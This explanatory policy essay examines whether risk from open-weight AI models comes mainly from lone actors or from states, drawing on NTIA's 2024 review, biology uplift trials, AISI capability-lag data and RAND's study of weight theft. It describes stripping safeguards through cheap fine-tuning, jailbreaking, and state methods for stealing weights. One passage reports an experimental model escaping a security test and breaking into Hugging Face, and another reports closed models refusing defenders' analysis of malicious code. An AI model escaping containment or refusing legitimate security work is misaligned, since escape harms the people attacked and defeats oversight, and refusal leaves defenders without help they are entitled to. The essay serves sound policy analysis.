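# Does open-weight AI risk come mainly from lone actors, since states can build their own models?

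## What is the dispute, and how did the US government's 2024 review weigh the two kinds of actor?

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. These are set during training and determine what the model produces for any given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with modest extra software. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, which makes it a closed model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download but often keeping the training data and code private. Examples include Meta's Llama series and several models from the French company Mistral.

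Policymakers and researchers disagree about whether the risk from published model weights comes mainly from lone actors, meaning individuals or small groups with little money, staff or equipment and no state behind them. Those who think it does argue that governments can build or steal comparable models whatever developers publish. Others argue that free weights also reduce the money, time and expertise that state programmes need. The answer affects what a government should do, because tighter rules on buying laboratory materials might stop an amateur but would do little to hinder a foreign military laboratory.

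### What changes when a developer publishes weights

In October 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report to the president on AI models with widely available weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), handled the review and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), starts from three consequences of releasing a model's weights.

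Users can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset to specialise it or change its behaviour. This takes far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. They can also strip out its safeguards. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a mid-sized version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without spoiling its performance. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training the Llama 2 series at around $6 million in rented computing time.

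The developer of an open-weight model also can't see what people do with it, because they run it on their own or rented machines. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, look for abuse and close accounts. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers using two of its GPT models, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public.

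Release is also permanent, because a hosting site can delete its own copy of a file but not the copies on other people's disks. Mistral distributed one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

Closed models are not safe either, since people can talk them into forbidden answers ("jailbreaking") or fine-tune them through the developer's own interface. But NTIA argued that developers of closed models have countermeasures that do not work reliably once the weights are released. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that running and fine-tuning the largest models is impracticable on consumer hardware (Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*). An individual may therefore have to rent machines, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that companies which specialise in hosting models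 know which ones their customers run, so some monitoring remains possible. A government with its own data centre has no such company monitoring it, so the loss of oversight is, if anything, more complete for states than for amateurs.

### The lone-actor argument and the reply

The lone-actor argument takes four steps:

1. Publishing weights adds risk only so far as it helps someone do harm beyond what they could have done by other means.
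2. States have other means. A capable government can train a comparable model or steal one.
3. Individuals do not. They cannot train such a model, and if they turn to a closed one its developer can refuse them, watch them and lock them out.
4. So publication adds risk mainly through individuals.

This argument is partly right. RAND, a US research organisation, made a related point when it advised NTIA that anyone trying to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable ones. Withholding the weights achieves little against a rival that can easily build an equivalent model.

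Even a government that could train its own model can gain a lot from free weights, because they save it from having to find the chips, pay the engineers and wait for the result. Withers wrote that release gives a "significant head start" to those "unwilling or unable" to train a model from scratch, and "unwilling" covers states that could train one but choose not to. States also differ in what they can build, and some could not match a leading model at any price they would pay.

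Another reply to the lone-actor argument is that in some fields a model may help skilled users more than unskilled ones. The lone-actor argument assumes that a model substitutes for expertise, so the least skilled gain most. Withers gives hacking as an example. He argued that models were still poor at sophisticated attacks in 2024, partly because the most useful training data (working exploits, and records of how people developed them) is scarce in public. State hacking units may hold such data privately, and could fine-tune a downloaded model on it. NTIA likewise thought fine-tuning could especially help attackers who operate often enough to have rich data and places to experiment. It also cited a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected any near-term uplift (improvement in performance with a model's help) in finding and exploiting software flaws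 to go to attackers who were already capable. That group includes well-organised criminals as well as states, but not amateurs.

Some of Withers's points also support the lone-actor view. He thought that knowledge of how to design and train models could matter for longer than any one set of weights, and that rivals who rely on American models may neglect their own research. How large a head start those models give rivals, and whether it outweighs the harm to their own research, are empirical questions that neither argument settles.

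### The marginal-risk framework

The two sides disagree about how much risk releasing open models adds. Kapoor and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning the extra risk to society from open models compared with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. They proposed a six-step framework for assessing it, which they illustrate with software that searches other software for exploitable flaws.

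1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here Kapoor and colleagues note that individual hackers and state-sponsored groups differ in both methods and means. Their example admits individuals, small groups and state-sponsored attackers.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free, and sophisticated attackers use them often.
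3. Describe the defences that exist already. Companies layer their protections, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating this kind of search with an open model. They added that a closed model's developer would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's.
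5. Ask how easily defenders could answer the new risk. Language models had already improved one popular testing tool, so defenders stood to benefit as well.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models do not much change the balance between attack and defence.

On that basis they judged the marginal risk low. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their assumption about stronger models is the part most likely to be out of date. But they found that the marginal risk was already considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The culprits were typically individuals or online groups, and many of the models involved could run on a phone.

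Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse. The actors considered in those studies are directly relevant here.

| Misuse | Who would do it, according to the study | Evidence of marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails tailored to the victim | Low-skilled scammers | None |
| Cyberattack with malware | No clear actor | None |
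| Disinformation | Propagandists | None |
| Biological weapons | Individuals without training | None |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Malicious users, with or without technical skill | Partial |
| Sexual images without consent | People who need no technical skill | Partial |
| Child sexual abuse material | Hobbyist groups and forums | Clear |

Kapoor and colleagues considered six of the seven analyses too incomplete to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong. Most of the list concerns individuals. Governments appear mainly under disinformation, where the study's examples of existing mass-produced content included Chinese and Russian state operations. None of the seven analyses covers what a government gains by using a downloaded model to strengthen its own army, intelligence service or AI industry. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model for its analysts, for example, falls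 under none of the seven headings. The clearest results are about individuals, so they do not show that states gain less.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. They add that it covers only known dangers, and that it can show that several companies would need to act together but cannot make them do so. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the absence of widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

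### The baseline depends on the actor

The idea of marginal risk passed quickly into government. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, published a submission urging NTIA to adopt it, and NTIA found that commenters generally agreed. For its own review NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk differs in size between open-weight models and closed models of the same class.
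- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall within the review (those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for instance).
- It comes from future releases, over and above the risk from weights already in wide circulation. NTIA thought this mattered most for policies that would restrict release.

All three compare one technology with another. None mentions the person or government using it, and yet the comparison comes out differently for each. A simple expression makes this visible. It is an aid to following the dispute and not a formula from NTIA or from Kapoor and colleagues:

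added expected harm = chance of an attempt × (chance of success with the weights − chance of success with the next best option) × harm if the attempt succeeds

An individual's next best option might be a search engine, a jailbroken closed model or last year's open-weight model. A state might instead use its own model, a stolen one, or an ordinary account with a closed provider under a false name. The lone-actor argument is that the bracketed term is large for individuals and close to zero for states, but that term is only one of three factors.

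An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a thousand individuals each have a 1% chance of attempting some attack, the weights raise their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a success does 10,000 units of harm. The added expected harm is 200 units. Now suppose one state has a 20% chance of attempting a larger attack, the weights raise its chance of success from 60% to 62%, and a success does 50,000 units of harm. The added expected harm is again 200 units, even though the weights tripled the individuals' chance of success and barely changed the state's. If the state gained one percentage point instead of two, individuals would account for two thirds of the total. If instead deterrence cut the state's chance of attempting an attack from 20% to 2%, they would account for about nine tenths. So the risk could well come mainly from lone actors, but showing that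 states have alternatives does not establish this.

The formula also holds fixed the chance that someone makes an attempt, which cheap tools may raise. And it shows no difference for a state that would have succeeded anyway, two years later and at much greater expense, unless "success" means success by a certain date and within a certain budget. Much of the argument that states are a main source of risk is about that saving, so a definition of marginal risk that ignores time and money settles the dispute without evidence.

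### Can the baseline ratchet upward?

One objection to NTIA's condition about existing releases is that small increases in risk can add up. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, and each model raises an amateur's chance of success by one percentage point over what was already available, the amateur's chance ends up ten points higher, even though every release looks harmless compared with the one before. The same can happen with states, as each release saves them a little more work than the last.

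NTIA looked at what the next release would add because nobody can withdraw weights that are already out, so a restriction works best on models not yet released. It cautioned that this approach does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" merely because equally unsafe ones exist, but it gave no rule to prevent that. One remedy is to measure each release against a fixed point as well, such as the models available in a given year. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this by allowing comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as with the status quo. The moving baseline suits a decision about one model, but on its own it is the wrong measure for a policy meant to cover many releases.

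The objection also weakens the lone-actor argument. Once a fairly capable open-weight model is in circulation, individuals can already use it, so the next release gives them only the improvement over that model. The same is true of a state that has a decent model of its own.

### How NTIA treated individuals and states

NTIA discussed the two kinds of actor in separate chapters and never weighed them against each other. Its chapter on public safety covers cyberattacks and the possibility that non-experts use models to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The emphasis on non-experts came partly from the executive order. The first example in the order's definition of the models under review is a model that substantially lowers the barrier to such weapons for people without training.

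NTIA saw two ways open weights could increase the weapons risk. They give more people access to the model, including people who could neither build one nor jailbreak a closed one. They also let altered versions spread, with instructions, without the developer's knowledge. NTIA weighed this against the evidence in mid-2024, when no available model, open or closed, gave more help with these tasks than the internet did. Information may also not be the hardest part, since producing the agent still takes skill and equipment. NTIA could not say how much easier it would be to modify an open model than to jailbreak a future closed one, or how the answer changes with the user's expertise. It found the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear and likely to vary with the attacker's existing abilities.

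The geopolitical chapter concerns what NTIA calls "countries of concern". Developers there could use American open-weight models instead of spending money and time building their own. Companies could put the savings into products, and governments that would have subsidised training could spend on talent or other technologies. Engineers could study the models to learn how to build better ones. Armed forces could run them cheaply, in places with poor network connections and without the developer being able to monitor their use. All this could make US export controls on advanced chips less effective. Those controls are meant to slow rivals' military AI by limiting their compute, the processing power needed to train and run models.

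This reasoning rested partly on the US lead in 2024, when many US open-weight models were better than most closed models developed elsewhere. That lead soon became less secure. Özcan and colleagues describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek brought an open-weight model close to the best closed ones in 2025. A state has less to gain from foreign weights when domestic companies publish their own.

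The hackers whom OpenAI had disrupted were using closed models, which NTIA also took as a sign that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones are available. This supports the view that states have alternatives to open weights. But an American company could monitor the hackers' use of its models and cut off their access, and a state could avoid both by switching to downloaded weights.

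NTIA called the size of the marginal risk from states' military and intelligence research "unknown", along with how much US open-weight models help those countries develop AI. It was also uncertain about the trade-off between using open models and doing research at home, which it said would depend on the country. It did not rank individuals or states as the greater risk. In one sentence about models that create new biological or cyber threats, it warned of users "from foreign nations to amateur technologists".

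NTIA gave lone actors more attention than states, though its conclusion treated the two more evenly. Its summary of the open questions gave weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images as examples, but not the resources that states might save. Its one worked example of how to monitor a risk concerned a "domestic malicious actor" who builds a weapon. In a grid, NTIA suggested responses based on how much education that person would need and how hard the materials would be to buy. For heavily regulated materials, it suggested restricting models if an average adult could build the weapon, and doing nothing if it took a specialised doctorate. NTIA separated this danger from that of scientifically sophisticated actors inventing more potent weapons, and it offered no matching grid for a foreign government. The choice of example more likely reflects how much easier it is to set thresholds for an individual's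 education and materials than for a national research programme, rather than a judgement that lone actors pose the greater risk.

NTIA recommended no restrictions for now because it found too little evidence either to justify them or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government gather evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if models crossed them. It suggested tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model's gaining an ability and an open-weight model's matching it. Commenters who gave an estimate in 2024 put the gap at between six months and a year and a half. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and that proof of a danger might come only after the release of the model that posed it. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the review in January 2025. In July 2025, when Özcan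 and colleagues were writing, the United States had no enforceable rules specific to open-weight models.

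## How much do published weights add for individuals and small groups?

### Why the argument centres on biology

What one person can carry, buy or build usually limits the harm that person can do. A contagious pathogen is an exception because, once released, it spreads with no further effort by the attacker. Few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill to produce one, and that has been an important protection. If a language model could supply that expertise, someone with modest means might do harm on a scale that otherwise takes an army.

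Governments also have less leverage over such a person than over another government. A state that releases a pathogen risks retaliation against its cities and armed forces, and its own people may catch the disease. An individual might expect to die in the attack or never be found, which leaves little for anyone to threaten. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends deterring states by making clear that rivals will sabotage any government's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. For "rogue actors" it recommends nonproliferation, which means denying them any access to AI that could serve as a weapon, such as systems that work as capable hackers or virologists.

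Deterrence is a good reason to expect fewer attempts from states than their abilities would suggest, but it doesn't show how much the weights help whoever does make an attempt. Deterrence also requires the victim to know who was responsible, which a government acting in secret would try to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence in a race for AI dominance, so their proposal is not evidence that states would hold back from a biological attack.

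### The early tests

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon whose participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one with them removed. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. The hackathon measured only access to knowledge, and it had no comparison group using a search engine alone, so it could not show how much the model added to what participants could have found online.

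In a 2024 RAND red-team study, in which researchers played attackers, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The study measured knowledge and planning, and the models it used are now very old.

### Knowledge: a large effect by 2025

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found something quite different with mid-2025 models. They gave biology novices difficult computer-based problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each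 under one of the two conditions.

Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. That comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models. The written results also come from only ten people. Even so, the whole confidence interval is far above 1, so the effect on knowledge is hard to dismiss.

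The study measured what AI adds to internet access, not what open weights add to closed models. The main models available were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with their safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. So in mid-2025, a lone actor who wanted this kind of information had little need to download an open-weight model.

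That could change as closed models become harder to misuse. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures partly because it had found, in its own small trials, notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons. The better such measures work, the more an individual gains from an equally capable model without them. When closed models have weak safeguards, the marginal risk of open weights looks small only because the closed models are dangerous too.

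### Laboratory success: a small and uncertain effect

Answering questions about biology is very different from making something in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of laboratory success, the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

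Four participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Participants with models did better at one of the core tasks, growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without completed the step.

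So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. So Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and more than a doubling of a novice's chances, but it probably excludes an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found for knowledge.

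Hong and colleagues suggest that so much knowledge led to so little success because novices, unlike trained scientists, cannot tell when a model is wrong and do not know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing genetic material. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

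The models in this trial ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. In that respect they resembled an open-weight model of the same ability with its safeguards removed, so the result is a fair guide to how much such a model would have helped a novice in 2025. However, the trial did not compare open and closed models, so it did not measure the extra effect of publishing weights.

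### Are materials and skill still the bottleneck?

The trial is the best evidence for the objection, also raised by NTIA, that equipment and skill are harder to get than information. If so, published weights add little for lone actors, and governments should focus on who can buy the materials. Lone actors would also face greater obstacles than the trial's participants did. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and no participant had to complete the whole process.

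One reply is that some novices can get past the skill barrier without models. Of the people who had almost no experience and worked without models, five, or about one in fifteen, completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, so they overestimated both the models' effect and how well novices would do in general. When the potential harm is a pandemic, even a small increase in a small probability may matter a great deal if enough people try.

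The evidence is also old, since the trial ended in August 2025. Hong and colleagues say it should not be used as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them, which suggests that the novices left much of the available help unused. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Troubleshooting is close to the kind of skill that, according to the objection, models lack, though Hong and colleagues' results are a reason not to read too much into test scores.

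The objection is strongest for complete amateurs. A small group that includes a trained biologist already has some of the manual skill and can recognise a bad answer. If Hong and colleagues are right about why novices struggled, that group would get more out of the same model than an amateur would, though no trial described here measured this. The group would still count as a lone-actor risk, since it may have little money and no state behind it, but this risk involves far fewer people than "anyone with a laptop" suggests.

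### The extra effect of open weights

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI made the most direct attempt to measure what publishing weights adds. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might. They removed its tendency to refuse, trained it further on biology, and trained it to use a web browser better. They then compared it on biology tests with three Chinese open-weight models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that would not refuse.

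The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. It stayed below OpenAI's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not significantly advance them.

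The study tested models on benchmarks, without human participants, so it shows how capable a downloaded model could be but not what a person would achieve with it. OpenAI was also judging its own product, but one bias ran against its interest. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

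The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. A lone actor would hardly fit this description, but a rich private organisation might, and so might a government without an advanced AI industry. Assembling some of the training data also took more expertise than a novice would have. An amateur could use an altered model that somebody else had made and shared, but would be unlikely to make one this capable. The study therefore gives an upper limit on what novices could get from gpt-oss, which more expert and better-funded groups are more likely to reach.

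Its reassuring conclusion applies only to one release at one time. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology. Comparing each release with the open models already available also lets the level of danger rise gradually, as the previous section explained.

### How long do closed models stay ahead?

Safeguards on a closed model keep a capability from lone actors only until an open-weight model matches it. AISI's trends report, drawing on outside data, estimates that open-weight models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports AISI's own tests of hacking ability, which found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

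AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of one seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks. Safeguards barely hindered the testing.

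Price is not much of an obstacle for an individual either. At the developers' advertised rates, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a customer who pays these rates is using someone else's machines, and the host may notice what the customer is doing with them.

The lag between closed and open-weight models lets companies with access to the best closed models use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers get similarly capable models without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would bring open-weight equivalents between August and November. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether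 open models would reproduce those jumps, but a defender who needs a year to replace old systems cannot safely assume that open models will take that long to catch up.

AISI's figures cover only hacking, and it warns against extending them to other abilities. If open-weight models trailed in biology by the general gap of four to eight months, models comparable to ChatGPT Agent would have appeared between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. This is an extrapolation, not a test result, but it is reason enough not to rely on the gpt-oss findings today. Defenders would also find a short lag harder to use in biology, since improving disease surveillance or vaccine production probably takes longer than fixing software.

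### Lone actors in US–China diplomacy

In May 2026 the fear of lone actors became the stated basis for AI talks between the US and China. Lawder, reporting for Reuters around the time of the Beijing summit, wrote that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Semafor found that some Americans who saw value in such a channel were still wary of trusting China, while others thought it could backfire.

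The framing is attractive because both governments would suffer from a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks started by a private group, and an agreement about private groups does not require either to limit its own programmes.

By the autumn the subject had shifted. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent said in September he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models". The first dialogue took place that month in New York, where the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this proposal with President Trump's public position that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Washington summit then produced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.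 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main AI result he described after the meeting was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule applies to states. An incident channel might help after a private attack, and shared tests might identify dangerous models, but none of these reported outcomes restricts who can obtain a model.

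The aim announced in May is a reason to include open weights in the talks, because two governments cannot keep a model from non-state actors while companies in either country publish models of similar strength for anyone to download. Much of the supply of open-weight models is Chinese. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. The US cannot regulate those developers, so limiting what they release would need Beijing's consent.

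Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. That is a strong argument against the United States acting alone, but a weaker one against a joint agreement, which would be meant to cover developers in other countries. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, and a joint agreement would not address that concern.

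People defending against cyberattacks also have reason to want open models. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with closed American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, described the incident to the UN Security Council and argued that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. A ban on open models could therefore hurt legitimate users, though closed developers could meet part of the need by giving trusted defenders less restricted access.

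China would also be giving up more than the United States. Its developers promote their models on openness, and in July Beijing launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 member countries, which it presents to the developing world as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A narrow agreement would be easier to defend against that charge than a general limit on open weights. The two governments could, for instance, use their shared testing methods to identify models that give real help with biological weapons, and ask developers to withhold only those.

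## Could states build or steal comparable models anyway?

A state that wants a model as good as the best closed ones can train one, steal one, or use distillation, without waiting for anyone to publish the weights. Distillation means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, obtained through the developer's public service. The states that could use each route differ, although the lone-actor argument assumes that states in general have these options.

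### Which states can train their own

By late 2026, only American and Chinese developers had produced models near the frontier. The strongest came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers were some months behind, as AISI's hacking tests had shown. In September, Anthropic warned that a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

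France's Mistral trains its own large models, but they trail the American and Chinese leaders. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but its parent company is American. South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have domestic developers, but none has caught up. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no publicly known model near the frontier.

A government starting from nothing would have to find engineers and spend far more than the $5.6 million often cited as proof that a newcomer can catch up cheaply. DeepSeek gave that figure for the computing cost of its final V3 training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, which is closer to what such a government would face.

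The United States can build its own leading models, and China can do so with a delay. Almost all other governments, including several that the United States regards as hostile, cannot for now. But some of those hostile states are good at hacking, so they may be able to steal a leading model even if they cannot train one. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

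### Zuckerberg's argument from theft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of the argument that secrecy is futile. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024 as Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, he considered small-scale actors and states separately.

He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms from public information. But he argued that governments and large institutions can keep smaller actors in check because they have more compute, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. He compared this to Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones. His argument is more convincing for spam or hacking than for biology, where extra compute does not quickly produce vaccines.

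Zuckerberg made a separate argument about hostile states, which may have as much compute as the defenders. Some people wanted the United States to close its models to keep them from China. He thought this would fail and only disadvantage America and its allies. Rival governments are good at espionage, he wrote, a model that fits "on a thumb drive" is relatively easy to steal, and most technology companies are far from being able to prevent it. Closing models would therefore probably leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. It would also make the United States more likely to lose its lead. He preferred an open ecosystem in which leading companies work closely with the American government and its allies, so that they benefit first from each advance.

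Zuckerberg also said that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to like the argument's conclusion, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. A year later, in July 2025, he was more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If theft makes secrecy useless against states, any safety benefit from withholding models must come from keeping them away from smaller actors.

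### What it takes to steal weights

Shortly before Zuckerberg's letter, RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a leading model and what would stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 methods of attack, including bribery, physical break-ins, tricking employees, compromising suppliers and exploiting out-of-date software. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

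RAND sorted attackers into five levels by what they can put into a single operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
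| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The leading states can run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. State operations at both levels can also draw on government resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications.

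Each security level describes the protection that would probably defeat the matching level of attacker. Security level 3 calls for two independent layers of defence, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight, because a capable attacker is assumed to get through some of them. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

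RAND's experts scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to work for each type of attacker against an average technology company with basic protection. A method counted as working if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the whole theft would succeed. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three lower levels of attacker but feasible for states. A company can therefore be safe from criminals and still be exposed to a foreign intelligence service. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed about states. Some thought level 3 security would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

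RAND's findings support Zuckerberg on one important point, that a company in 2024 could not be confident of keeping its weights from the most capable states. But RAND disagreed with him about the size of the files. It expected leading models to take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block, and at level 4 it recommended hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. Experts were divided on these limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and would interfere with legitimate use.

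### Does the risk of theft justify publishing?

Suppose a state has a 60% chance of stealing a particular model within a year. Publishing the weights makes it certain that the state can get the model, and lets it do so immediately. It also gives the model to every government that had no realistic chance of stealing it. The argument that states could steal the model anyway therefore justifies publication only if theft is nearly certain and would happen quickly, or if the benefits of openness outweigh what the state gains.

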